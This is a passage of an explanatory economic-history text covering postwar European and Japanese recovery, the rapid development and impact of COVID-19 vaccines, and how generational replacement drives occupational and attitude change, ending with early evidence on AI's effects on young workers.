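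The gains appeared only after the first big transport projects were finished, which makes it less likely that they were a side effect of the bombing. But transport alone probably doesn't explain the largest figures, and the estimated effect on the number of industrial firms shrinks after accounting for the Italian government's own spending. The industrial gap between provinces peaked in 1971 and then narrowed. Some of the gain may also have come at the expense of neighbouring provinces, so the study cannot show how much the plan raised Italy's total output. It is still good evidence that the aid did more than change policy.

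Another part of the programme taught American methods directly. From 1952 the United States paid for Italian managers to visit American companies and lent other firms money to buy American machines. Small and medium-sized manufacturers in five regions had already applied when the United States unexpectedly cut the budget, leaving only one province in each region eligible. Giorcelli (2019), in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*, compared applicants in those provinces with similar applicants excluded by the cut.

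Microeconomic Insights' *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run* reports that 90 percent of the firms that had sent managers to America were still in business fifteen years later, against 68 percent of the comparison firms. Productivity at the firms that sent managers rose by 15 percent within a year and 49 percent over fifteen years. The managers learned mostly mundane practices, such as servicing machines regularly and keeping track of orders. Firms that received only machines improved for about ten years, then stopped. Firms that received both machines and management training gained more than the sum of the two separate effects.

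The study measures productivity by the value of sales, so part of the gain could come from higher prices due to better branding. The firms also chose to apply, and those that did not were smaller and less productive. Even so, the budget cut makes this some of the strongest evidence on how catch-up growth works inside a firm. The methods hardly spread to competitors, partly because 88 percent of the managers who made the trip were still at the same company fifteen years later.

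### Wage restraint, welfare and new constitutions

Rebuilding required high investment, so households had to consume less than they could have. Workers might accept small pay rises if they trusted employers to spend the profits on machines instead of dividends, but they had reason to doubt this. Employers also had reason to fear that unions would strike for a larger share once the machines were bought, which might discourage them from investing.

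Eichengreen argues in a 2007 book that postwar institutions made these promises believable. From 1951, West German workers' representatives held half the seats on the supervisory boards of coal and steel companies, and from 1952 a third of the seats at other large companies, so they could see where the profits went. The Dutch government approved wage rises nationwide until the 1960s. Social insurance gave workers something in return. Britain introduced national insurance and a free health service in the late 1940s, and in 1957 West Germany tied pensions to current wages, which raised the average pension by more than 60 percent.

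The economist Charles Kindleberger offered a simpler explanation in 1967. Refugees in West Germany and farm workers in southern Italy were competing for factory jobs, which would have held wages down even without a bargain. By the late 1960s spare labour was running out in much of Western Europe, and strikes in France and Italy in 1968 and 1969 won large pay rises. The labour surplus and wage restraint ended at about the same time, which fits both explanations, so the timing does not show which mattered more. The bargain also suited an economy that was copying known methods, and some economists think it later slowed innovation.

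New constitutions aimed to prevent a return to dictatorship. In 1946, in the first national vote open to women, Italians chose to abolish the monarchy. Italy's new constitution took effect in 1948. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 lets parliament remove a chancellor only by electing a successor, because in the early 1930s parties that agreed on little else had combined to bring governments down. The Basic Law also created a court that can strike down laws.

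### Occupation and recovery in Japan

American bombing burned large parts of more than sixty Japanese cities. Yet the economists Donald Davis and David Weinstein found in 2002 that the typical bombed city had regained its former size relative to other cities within about fifteen years, which is consistent with the theory of reconstruction growth.

The Allied occupation of Japan, led by General Douglas MacArthur, lasted from 1945 to 1952 and worked through the existing bureaucracy. The constitution of 1947 reduced the emperor to a symbol, guaranteed women equal rights and renounced war. It also required every minister to be a civilian, ending the independence that the Meiji constitution had given the army and navy. Workers gained the right to organise, and by 1949 more than half of employees belonged to a union.

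Japan's land reform took rents away from the old elite. The government bought all land held by absentee owners, and most of what resident landlords rented out, at prices that inflation soon made trivial, and sold it to the tenants. The share of farmland that tenants worked fell from about 46 percent to 10 percent, and American advisers later encouraged similar reforms in Taiwan and South Korea. The occupation authorities were less thorough with big business. They dissolved the holding companies of family conglomerates such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi, but as the Cold War began they dropped most of their plans to break up large firms.

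Japanese consumer prices rose by more than 80 percent in 1948, partly because a state bank was creating money to lend to coal and steel companies. In 1949 the United States sent Joseph Dodge, a Detroit banker, who made the government balance its budget, stopped the bank's new lending and fixed the yen at 360 to the dollar. Inflation ended, but many firms could no longer borrow or sell their goods. The national railways dismissed about 95,000 workers. Toyota came close to bankruptcy in 1950 and cut about a quarter of its workforce, and its founder resigned.

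Weeks later the Korean War began, and the American army ordered trucks from Toyota. In 1952 and 1953 American military spending in Japan earned the country about $800 million a year, equal to more than 60 percent of its exports. The dollars mattered as much as the orders, because Japan needed them to import machinery and raw materials. It is impossible to know how Dodge's policy would have turned out without the war. The war also cannot explain the next two decades, when Japan kept growing around 8 percent a year by investing heavily and buying foreign technology.

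From the mid-1950s, after unions had lost several bitter strikes, large Japanese companies increasingly offered their regular male workers secure jobs in return for cooperation in introducing new machinery. Women, temporary staff and workers at small suppliers mostly had no such security.

### What changed after 1918

The victors of the First World War set Germany's reparations at 132 billion gold marks in 1921 but expected to collect only about 50 billion, close to a year of Germany's prewar national income. The United States wanted its allies to repay about $10 billion in war debts, which made them less willing to forgive Germany's reparations. From 1924 Germany paid reparations largely with money it borrowed from private American lenders. When that lending largely stopped after 1928, Germany had to cut spending during a slump, and its banks collapsed in 1931.

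Most American aid after 1945 came as grants. World Finance's *The German economic miracle, then and now* describes the London Debt Agreement of 1953, in which West Germany promised to repay foreign loans from before the Nazi period and postwar loans from Western governments, but not Nazi war debts. Its creditors put off reparations indefinitely and cut the remaining debt by about half. Most European governments kept rationing and price controls for several years after the war, which helped them avoid runaway inflation like that of the early 1920s.

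These terms did not apply to the Soviet zone, where Germans paid reparations on a much larger scale. A 1995 study found that East Germany lost 30 percent of the industrial capital that had survived the war. Later research found that industrial capital there had grown by more than 40 percent between 1936 and 1944, but by 1948 was only about four-fifths of its prewar level. Vonyó thinks the division of Germany saved the West from this burden. East German factories also lost their western suppliers and customers, and many skilled workers left, so reparations account for only part of the gap between the two states.

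## How COVID-19 vaccines were developed within a year

Vaccine makers in 2020 took eleven months to turn knowledge that others had built up over decades into a finished product. Existing knowledge had also helped Western Europe and Japan recover quickly after the Second World War, because bombing had destroyed buildings but people had kept their skills.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | Chinese scientists publish the genome of the new coronavirus |
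| 13 January | The American company Moderna settles the design of its vaccine |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| 15 May | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed, its vaccine programme |
| 27 July | Moderna and the partners Pfizer and BioNTech begin their final, large trials |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works |
| 2 December | Britain authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
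| 11 and 18 December | The United States authorises the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines |

Britain authorized a COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published. Developing a new vaccine usually takes about ten years, and the previous record was a little over four years, for the mumps vaccine that the United States licensed in 1967. Russia had approved a COVID-19 vaccine in August, before the vaccine's large trial had begun.

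Moderna designed its vaccine in two days, and the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorised it 340 days later. Almost all the work was in testing the vaccine and learning to make it in bulk.

### Where the speed came from

The first two American vaccines used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Manufacturers don't have to grow the virus, because the injected mRNA causes some of the body's cells to make the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. The immune system then learns to recognise the spike protein.

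Scientists had solved the main problems before 2020. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of mRNA's building blocks prevented a harmful inflammatory reaction. Other researchers developed the tiny fat droplets that carry mRNA into cells. By 2017 a group studying MERS, a related coronavirus, had found that two small changes hold the spike protein in the shape that produces the best antibodies, and both mRNA vaccines used those changes.

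*Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, describes how six companies shortened vaccine development. All six had worked with their type of vaccine before. One already had more than ten animal safety studies of the same technology and did not repeat them. At least half began human trials before finishing some of their animal studies.

Companies normally run trials one after another to avoid paying for a large trial of a vaccine that a small trial would have ruled out. In 2020 every company that reached the final phase started it before its first phase had ended. One company said it might usually spend six months reviewing data before a final trial, but this time took three weeks. Another didn't look for the lowest effective dose and accepted that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary.

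High infection rates also helped, because a vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have fallen ill:

waiting time = cases needed / (people given a dummy injection × share who fall ill each month)

Vaccine trials finish faster when infection is common, because they must wait for enough volunteers to fall ill. Pfizer's trial gave the vaccine to about half its volunteers and a placebo to the rest. It ended with 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group, so the vaccine had prevented about 95 percent of cases (1 − 8/162). If 18,000 people receive the placebo and 0.5 percent of them fall ill each month, 162 cases appear in less than two months. At a tenth of that rate, they would take a year and a half. The outbreak of SARS, another coronavirus, ended in 2003 before anyone could test a vaccine in this way.

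Regulators saved time too. They normally wait for a complete application, but British and European officials used "rolling review", reading each set of data as it arrived. The FDA took three weeks to decide on Pfizer's application for emergency authorisation, which requires less evidence than a full licence. A decision on a full licence usually takes ten months or more.

### Steps that stayed

Each company still tested its vaccine on a small group before giving it to thousands of people. The final trials enrolled about 44,000 volunteers for Pfizer and 30,000 for Moderna. The FDA also required about two months of safety monitoring after the second dose for the typical volunteer. A normal licence requires six months, but most side effects appear within six weeks.

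Manufacturing was harder to speed up. Factories had to wait 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week, and too few plants could fill vials. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, while Operation Warp Speed was aiming for 300 million.

The government gave 18 supply contracts priority over other orders, using a Cold War law that grew out of the wartime rating system. The ratings remained effective because few contracts had them, whereas the A-1 grade lost its effect in 1941 because too many did. They still displaced other products. Horizon Therapeutics, for example, ran short of a drug for thyroid eye disease because its contractor had to make vaccines first.

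### Paying for factories that might be useless

Companies normally wait for trial results before building a factory, which was too slow in the pandemic. Economists who advised governments during 2020 estimate in *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) that raising the world's capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year (a course is the doses one person needs) was worth $1.75 trillion to society. It would have earned the companies about $30 billion in extra revenue, less than 2 percent of that, so companies left to themselves would build far too little.

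Their calculation for an mRNA vaccine in its final trial in August 2020 began with its chance of success:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.216, or about 22 percent

The four numbers are the chances that any vaccine could work against this virus, that mRNA vaccines could work, that this type of mRNA vaccine had no hidden flaw, and that this candidate would get through its trial and into mass production.

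A factory that can make a million courses a month costs $120 million at the team's price of $10 for each course of yearly capacity. If government funding for the factory brings production forward by three months and the vaccine works, three million people get it who would otherwise have had to wait. With a 21.6 percent chance of success, that averages about 650,000 people, at $185 each. The true cost is lower, because a successful vaccine would have needed the factory anyway.

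In the team's model, faster vaccination was worth far more than that. The best plan for the United States was to build capacity for 27 vaccine candidates, at a cost of $170 per American and with expected benefits of $923. Nearly four-fifths of the capacity would probably have gone to waste. Half the budget would still have brought expected benefits of $775, because the first few candidates add the most to the chance that at least one works.

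Ahuja and colleagues also compared two ways to fund vaccine factories. "Push" funding covers a factory's cost in advance, while "pull" funding promises to buy doses if the vaccine succeeds. If two companies each need a $100 million factory, and one has a 20 percent chance of success and the other 80 percent, the first will build only if it is promised at least $500 million for a successful vaccine. A government that cannot tell the companies apart must promise both the same amount, and will pay out $500 million on average. Buying both factories would cost $200 million. The team therefore recommended mostly push funding, with companies paying part of the cost to discourage those with hopeless candidates from taking part.

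Operation Warp Speed combined direct funding with promises to buy vaccines. By the end of 2020 the US government had committed about $13 billion. It paid several companies for trials and factories, much as the wartime research office had paid for radar and penicillin. Pfizer accepted only a promise to buy, worth $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses, and built its factories at its own risk.

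According to the model, early investment let the United States finish vaccinating in July 2021 instead of October, a gain of $390 billion. The capacity the team had recommended would have moved the date up to March and gained another $167 billion. Team member Alex Tabarrok recalls in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that governments suffered "sticker shock" when the economists told rich countries to invest $100 billion or more.

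These figures probably overstate what extra spending would have achieved in the United States. The model assumes that people take the vaccine as soon as there is enough of it. In July 2021 there were plenty of doses, but only about half of Americans were fully vaccinated. Many experts also thought no amount of money could expand production much in the time available, and the team found that the net benefits were about twice as large if production could be expanded with more money. But the model's odds of success were too low. By early 2021 only one vaccine with substantial funding had definitely failed, an Australian one that made people test falsely positive for HIV.

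### How many lives the vaccines saved

The best-known estimate is that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in the first year of vaccination. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) estimated how fast the virus must have spread in each of 185 countries to cause the deaths that occurred, then simulated the same epidemics without vaccines. The 19.8 million figure is based on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. Using only officially reported COVID-19 deaths gives 14.4 million.

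Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024*, put the figure at 2.5 million over almost four years, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million. *JAMA Health Forum*, a medical journal, published the study in 2025. For each age group they multiplied four numbers:

deaths averted = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × share of those who would have died × protection against death

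For example, suppose that without vaccination, 20 percent of a million people would catch the virus and 0.5 percent of those infected would die. If the vaccine prevents 75 percent of deaths, vaccinating all of them would save 750 lives.

This method estimates that vaccines averted about 1.1 million deaths before the Omicron variant spread in late 2021, a thirteenth of Watson's lower figure. Much of the gap comes from the teams' different assumptions about a world without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that people and governments would have behaved as they did with vaccines. But rich countries lifted restrictions in 2021 because so many people were vaccinated. In the model, these countries lift restrictions even without vaccines, and huge waves of death follow. Real governments would probably have kept restrictions for longer, so part of the vaccines' benefit was letting people return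 to normal life sooner.

Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that only 20 percent of people vaccinated before their first infection would otherwise have caught the virus before Omicron. That figure is little more than a guess, and they also tested values from 10 to 40 percent. They used lower death rates and weaker protection than Watson's team. They also left out the benefit to unvaccinated people when the virus spreads less. That benefit and the effect of less crowded hospitals together made up about a fifth of Watson's total.

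Two other studies fall between them. *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports on a study of 141 countries. *Estimated number of lives directly saved by COVID-19 vaccination programs* (Meslé, Brown and colleagues, 2024) covers Europe up to March 2023. Ioannidis and colleagues cite its result as 1.6 million lives in 34 countries and territories, compared with Watson's 4.3 million for a somewhat larger region in the first year alone. The vaccines probably saved several million lives, and the 19.8 million estimate assumes that nobody would have responded to a far deadlier 2021.

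All these estimates compare the vaccines with no vaccine at all, but the value of developing them quickly depends on how many more people would have died had they arrived later. By Ioannidis's cautious estimate, the vaccines saved 1.1 million lives before Omicron. Vaccines that arrived a year later would have come too late to save those people.

### Slow delivery to poor countries

By 8 December 2021, a year after the first public vaccination, 69 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4 percent in low-income countries. COVAX, an international scheme to buy vaccines for poorer countries, aimed to cover 20 percent of the population in each by the end of that year. On 8 December, 41 countries were below that target and 96 were below the World Health Organization's goal of 40 percent. Watson's model, whose estimates are probably too high, implies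 that reaching 40 percent everywhere would have prevented another 600,000 deaths.

Rich countries had bought most of the early doses. Ahuja and colleagues explain that these countries preferred to buy alone because a joint scheme that shares doses by population would give them less for the same money. Early in 2021, Ahuja's team noted that most export contracts had held so far. Within months India, facing a terrible wave of its own, stopped most vaccine exports, and COVAX had been relying on an Indian manufacturer. Other doses arrived close to their expiry date.

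### Rare side effects

Vaccine trials can miss rare side effects. If 20,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular reaction, the true risk could still be as high as about 3 in 20,000. Early American reports put the rate of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, at 11 per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. The trials had excluded people with a history of such reactions.

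More serious problems emerged in the spring of 2021. The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines caused rare blood clots, some of them fatal, and several governments suspended or restricted them. The mRNA vaccines caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in about 40 of every million American males aged 12 to 29 after the second dose.

Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that recognised side effects killed roughly one person for every hundred the vaccines saved. But people under 30 account for less than 0.1 percent of the lives saved in that estimate, so the balance of benefit and harm is much closer for the young. Compensation was slow. American law shielded the manufacturers from most lawsuits and sent injured people to a federal programme, which by 2025 had received more than 10,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and paid a few dozen.

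### Trust and the retreat from mRNA

About four in five Americans had at least one dose, but only about 17 percent took the updated booster of 2022–23, and roughly 23 percent of adults took the 2024–25 vaccine. The low uptake is weak evidence of distrust, since most people had by then caught the virus and faced less risk. Surveys by Roy Perlis and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 72 percent of American adults in April 2020 to 40 percent in January 2024. Measles vaccination among children starting school also fell, from 95 percent to 92.5 percent in five years.

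The speed of development put some people off. In a June 2021 survey by KFF, an American health research organisation, about half of unvaccinated adults gave the vaccines' newness as a major reason for not getting vaccinated. Officials also overstated how well the vaccines worked. In July 2021 President Biden said that vaccinated people would not catch COVID-19. Protection against infection faded within months, though protection against severe illness lasted longer. Employers and governments then required vaccination, which made a medical choice political. Surveys cannot separate the effects of these factors from those of anger over school closures and lockdowns.

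Donald Trump's first administration created Operation Warp Speed, which had its main success with mRNA vaccines, but his second cut support for the technology. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. That August he ended nearly $500 million of federal funding for mRNA vaccine research, arguing that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory viruses. The public health specialist Syra Madad calls this a dangerous reversal in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*. Kennedy had also dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on who should receive which vaccines.

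The dispute continued through 2026. BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development* reports that a federal court blocked Kennedy's changes to vaccine policy. Critics quoted in CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* fear that new rules for the advisory committee will let him limit access anyway. mRNA technology still has support among scientists. *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot* (Lupkin, 2026) reports that an FDA panel unanimously backed Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine and that the agency was close to a decision by August. Another dispute concerns $600 million that Congress approved for Gavi, which helped run COVAX and supplies vaccines to poor countries. CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told lawmakers he wanted to resolve it.

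### A narrow goal

Vaccine developers in 2020 had a goal that anyone could check: fewer sick people in the vaccinated half of a trial than in the other half. The American government had committed $13 billion by the end of that year, about 0.06 percent of GDP, whereas spending on the Second World War peaked at 37 percent. Most people only had to accept two injections and could then return to their old lives. A fifth of Americans still refused, although nobody had to leave a farm, learn a new trade or give up a hereditary income.

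The virus was also a fairly easy target. Most infected people recover, so scientists knew the immune system could defeat it. HIV is much harder. In 1984 the American health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have since run several large trials, but there is still no licensed vaccine. Building factories early would not have helped, because no candidate worked well enough to be worth manufacturing.

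## How societies change as one generation replaces another

A vaccine can reach people of every age within months, but new occupations and beliefs usually spread more slowly, because young people take them up while older people keep the ones they have. A society can therefore change a great deal even if few of its members change. Social scientists call this cohort replacement. A cohort is the people born around the same time.

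The sociologist Karl Mannheim gave the classic account in his 1928 essay "The Problem of Generations". He imagined a society in which one generation lived for ever. Its members would have no need to teach their culture to anyone, and nobody would come to it for the first time. Real societies constantly receive newcomers without settled habits, and Mannheim called their first meeting with the culture "fresh contact". He thought that experiences from about the age of seventeen shaped how people understood everything later. But sharing a birth year did not guarantee a shared outlook, since a peasant in a remote district, untouched by the upheavals in the cities, might have little in common with a student of the same age.

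The physicist Max Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth prevails because its opponents "eventually die" and younger scientists grow up already used to the idea, not because the opponents are persuaded.

### The arithmetic of replacement

If careers last forty years and every age group is the same size, 2.5 percent of workers retire each year and newcomers take their places. Suppose an occupation holds 40 percent of all workers and nobody new joins it:

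share after t years = starting share × (1 − t/40)

The occupation falls to 30 percent after ten years and 10 percent after thirty, and nobody in it has had to change jobs.

If an occupation's share of workers must fall from 40 percent to 10 percent in ten years, retirement provides only 10 of the 30 points. The other 20 must come from people leaving in mid-career. In a country with 10 million workers, 4 million start in the occupation, 1 million retire, 2 million have to leave early and 1 million stay. Measures of occupational churn do not distinguish those who retire from those who have to leave early.

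The formula also shows how fast farming would have shrunk in the national episodes if no young people had become farmers and no farmers had left before retirement.

| Country and years | Farm share of workers at the start, % | Share at the end by retirement alone, % | Actual share at the end, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1928–1940 | 74 | 52 | 54 |
| South Korea, 1963–1995 | 63 | 13 | 12 |
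| Japan, 1950–1975 | 48 | 18 | 14 |
| Italy, 1951–1971 | 42 | 21 | 17 |
| China, 1978–2018 | 71 | 0 | 26 |

The fastest of these countries moved out of farming about as quickly as they would have if farmers had left only by retiring and no young people had replaced them, or slightly faster. Some young people did become farmers, so many adults must have left before retirement. This limit is rough, because farmers often work into old age, which slows replacement, while a growing workforce speeds it up. Still, it suggests that the Soviet government could have come close to its actual pace by recruiting young people into other work, without driving whole families off the land.

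### Who left the farms

*The Human Side of Structural Transformation* (Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo, 2021) measured how much generational replacement contributed to the decline of farm work, using censuses and labour surveys of men aged 25 to 59 in 52 countries. On average, the share of men in farming shrank by 2.1 percent a year. Among men born in the same year, it shrank by only 0.9 percent a year as they aged. The rest of the decline, an average of 56 percent across countries, came from younger men replacing older ones.

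Countries differed a great deal in how farming shrank. In Brazil many men left farming during their working lives. In Indonesia men of a given age group mostly stayed in the same kind of work, and farming shrank because each new cohort did less of it.

The 56 percent figure is probably too high, because a fifty-year-old may stay on the farm simply because moving is hard at that age. After adjusting for age, Porzio and colleagues estimate the contribution of new cohorts at a little under 40 percent.

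Vindas Quesada (2019), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation*, reports joint work with Bart Hobijn and Todd Schoellman on the United States since 1870 and 59 other countries. Without correcting for age, new cohorts accounted for 71 percent of the move out of farming in the United States and 66 percent elsewhere. They accounted for only 36 percent of the change in manufacturing in the United States and 23 percent elsewhere, so adults seem to have moved into and out of factories more readily. *Structural Transformation by Cohort* (Schoellman and Hobijn, 2017), an earlier version covering 47 countries, found that half of the movement between sectors within cohorts happened by age 30 and most of it by 40.

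Porzio and colleagues think later cohorts avoided farming largely because they had more schooling. Each extra year of school was associated with about 10 percent fewer people in farming. In Mozambique, the war of independence from 1964 to 1975 disrupted schools, and children due to start school in those years were more likely to farm as adults than the earlier trend implied. The same pattern appeared across 33 school reforms and 77 political events in other countries.

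But schooling may matter less than this suggests. Vindas Quesada and his co-authors sorted Americans into sixteen groups by sex, marital status and four levels of education. Changes in the size of these groups explained only a tenth of the move out of farming. Porzio and colleagues can reply that four levels of education are a crude measure of what people learn. But they also find that when fewer young people want to farm, food prices and farm wages rise, which draws some of them back. After this adjustment, better-educated cohorts explain about 20 percent of the move.

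### Factory work and computer work

Older workers have sometimes moved into new jobs almost as fast as the young. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how American men responded to the wave of technology that began around 1900 with electricity and assembly lines and the one that began around 1980 with computers.

After 1900, employment grew quickly in the occupations most tied to manufacturing, and the growth was only 21 percent larger among men aged 16 to 29 than among men aged 30 to 64. After 1980, pay in computer-intensive occupations rose fast, but their share of employment hardly grew until after 2000, and nearly all of that later growth came from younger men.

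Adão and colleagues attribute the difference to skills. They scored each occupation on how much manual, routine and cognitive work it involved. Manufacturing jobs in 1900 were fairly similar to other jobs, so a labourer could learn to run a machine. The occupations that gained most from computers, including scientist, instructor and manager, involved work unlike what most people did in 1980.

One weakness of the analysis is that it applies modern descriptions of occupations to 1900, because no comparable records exist for that time. Moving might simply have been easier for everyone in 1900, but that seems unlikely, since many new factory workers had to leave the countryside and had little insurance against losing a job.

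### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. An operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, which ran most of the network, installed dial equipment in exchanges serving more than half the country. Smaller cities usually switched to dial all at once, and the dates depended partly on chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939.

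*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used these differences to study more than 2,800 cities with up to 100,000 people. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. The lost jobs were nearly 2 percent of all employment for young, white, American-born women, the group that AT&T mostly hired. Yet women who reached working age afterwards were as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses, and much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before.

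The existing operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them in the next census and compared them with working women of similar age and family situation in the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were less likely to be working, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. The switch reduced a woman's chance of still being an operator a decade later by about 5 percentage points if she had been under 21, and by about 14 points if she had been over 25. Of 78 displaced operators in a government survey published in 1933, 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had spent time unemployed and then earned less.

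The new cohorts did well partly because other employers wanted to hire them. In cities that depended on manufacturing, and during the Depression, the loss of operator jobs seems to have outweighed the growth in other jobs.

### Scientists who die and voters who change their minds

Scientific fields change when leading scientists die, though Planck's explanation seems mostly wrong. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They compared each scientist's specialities with similar ones whose leading figures had lived. After the death, the scientist's collaborators published fewer papers in the field. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent on average, according to the working paper, and were unusually likely to be cited often.

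Max Planck claimed that a new scientific truth prevails because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" (2019) found that when eminent life scientists died, the newcomers to their fields were mostly researchers from other fields, so the change did not depend on a new generation growing up. Few of the dead scientists appear to have used their control of grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem to have been unwilling to challenge them. The study covers ordinary research, whereas Planck was probably thinking of revolutions like quantum mechanics. Direct tests of his claim have given it little support. In 1978, David Hull and two colleagues found that age explained less than a tenth of the differences in how readily British scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution.

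Adults' attitudes outside science are fairly stable. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed 183 questions that an American survey put to the same people three times at two-year intervals. If a woman who said she trusted the press in 2006 but not in 2008 had really changed her mind, her 2010 answer should be more like her 2008 answer than her 2006 one. If she was wavering around a settled view, it should be equally like both. The results were mixed but fitted settled views somewhat better. Lasting change was more common among younger people and on prominent public issues.

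These surveys followed each person for only four years in a fairly calm period. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer surveys and proposes that early experience has lasting effects but that adults can still change after major life events. Rapid transformations cause such events for many people at once, so adults may change more in those periods than Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest.

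Since the 1970s, opinion in rich democracies has changed both because new generations have replaced older ones and because people have changed their minds. The sociologists David Voas and Mark Chaves found in 2016 that religion has declined in the United States mainly because each cohort is less religious than the one before. Attitudes to same-sex marriage changed much faster. Gallup found that support among Americans rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2023.

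Generational replacement alone cannot explain a 44-point rise in support over 27 years. If adult life lasts about sixty years, about 45 percent of adults were replaced in that time. Even if the new adults were 60 points more supportive than the people who had died, support would have risen by only 27 points. Millions of adults must have changed their minds. Unlike farmers who moved to factory work, they did not have to learn a trade or leave home.

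### When change is faster than a generation

When an occupation shrinks faster than its members retire, a society can retrain the displaced workers, pay them an income without work, or exclude them. In the example with 10 million workers, 200,000 people a year would have to leave in mid-career, while 250,000 young people start work. Retraining everyone who left would take an adult education system almost as large as the one that prepares young people for work.

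East Germany after reunification in 1990 shows all three responses. Its factories and farms suddenly had to compete with Western ones, and employment fell by about a third in three years. The German government paid for early retirement from the age of 55 and sent hundreds of thousands of people on training courses, while many others spent years unemployed. Michael Lechner, Ruth Miquel and Conny Wunsch found in 2007 that most of the training reduced people's chances of work while they were on the courses but improved them over the following years. Long courses did not help men, many of whom had trained for building trades shortly before a construction boom ended. Retraining therefore depends on officials guessing correctly which jobs will exist. East Germany also had West German money to pay for its mistakes.

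Economic models give some idea of how much the speed of change matters. In *Too Fast to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), displaced workers compete for a limited number of retraining places. If two economies eventually automate the same amount of work, the training system in the faster one cannot cope, and more people permanently give up looking for work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) calculates that an improvement in AI would cut paid hours by 4.6 percent if it arrived all at once, but that hours would dip by only a quarter of a percent if firms adopted it over seven years. Both results depend on assumptions about how quickly people and firms adapt, which nobody has yet been able to check for AI.

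Young people can also soften a change if they see it coming. In a model by Vindas Quesada and his co-authors, young workers choose growing industries from the start because retraining later is difficult, and their choices speed up the shift. When the shift accelerates without warning, more workers move into services and push down wages there. Older service workers lose most, even though they were already in the growing industry.

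### Whether AI affects new or established workers first

The evidence so far suggests that AI has affected young workers first. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell about 13 percent relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. A 2025 study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found that firms adopting AI reduced their junior staff mainly by hiring fewer rather than dismissing more. In March 2026 Anthropic's economists reported no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers but tentative signs that firms were hiring fewer people in their early twenties.

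This is how an occupation shrinks by cohort replacement, as employers cut entry-level hiring but keep their existing workers. But AI may not be the whole cause. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The payroll study partly addresses this by comparing workers with different exposure to AI within the same firm.

Other data show no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had made no measurable difference to pay or hours in exposed occupations in Denmark by 2024. Esposito and Zhang, who both have posts at the AI company micro1, found no relationship between exposure to AI and American job creation or job losses up to early 2026. They note that this result could come from slow adoption or from AI having no effect. Their data count jobs but don't include workers' ages, so losses for the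 young and gains for older workers could cancel out. AI systems have also improved a great deal since most of these data were collected.

Young women who might have become telephone operators found other work because dial equipment closed one occupation while others were growing. New firms can also provide openings. Esposito and Zhang report that American firms founded in 1978 or later supplied 42 percent of payroll jobs by 1998, while firms that already existed had lost 5.7 million. But AI could end entry-level hiring in many office occupations at once, including the clerical work that employed those women. If careers last forty years, new workers equal to 2.5 percent of the workforce would still arrive every year. A profession that stops hiring beginners also has fewer experienced people to promote ten years later, but each firm has little reason to train beginners whom its rivals can then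 hire.

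## Catch-up growth, change at the frontier, and the comparison with AI

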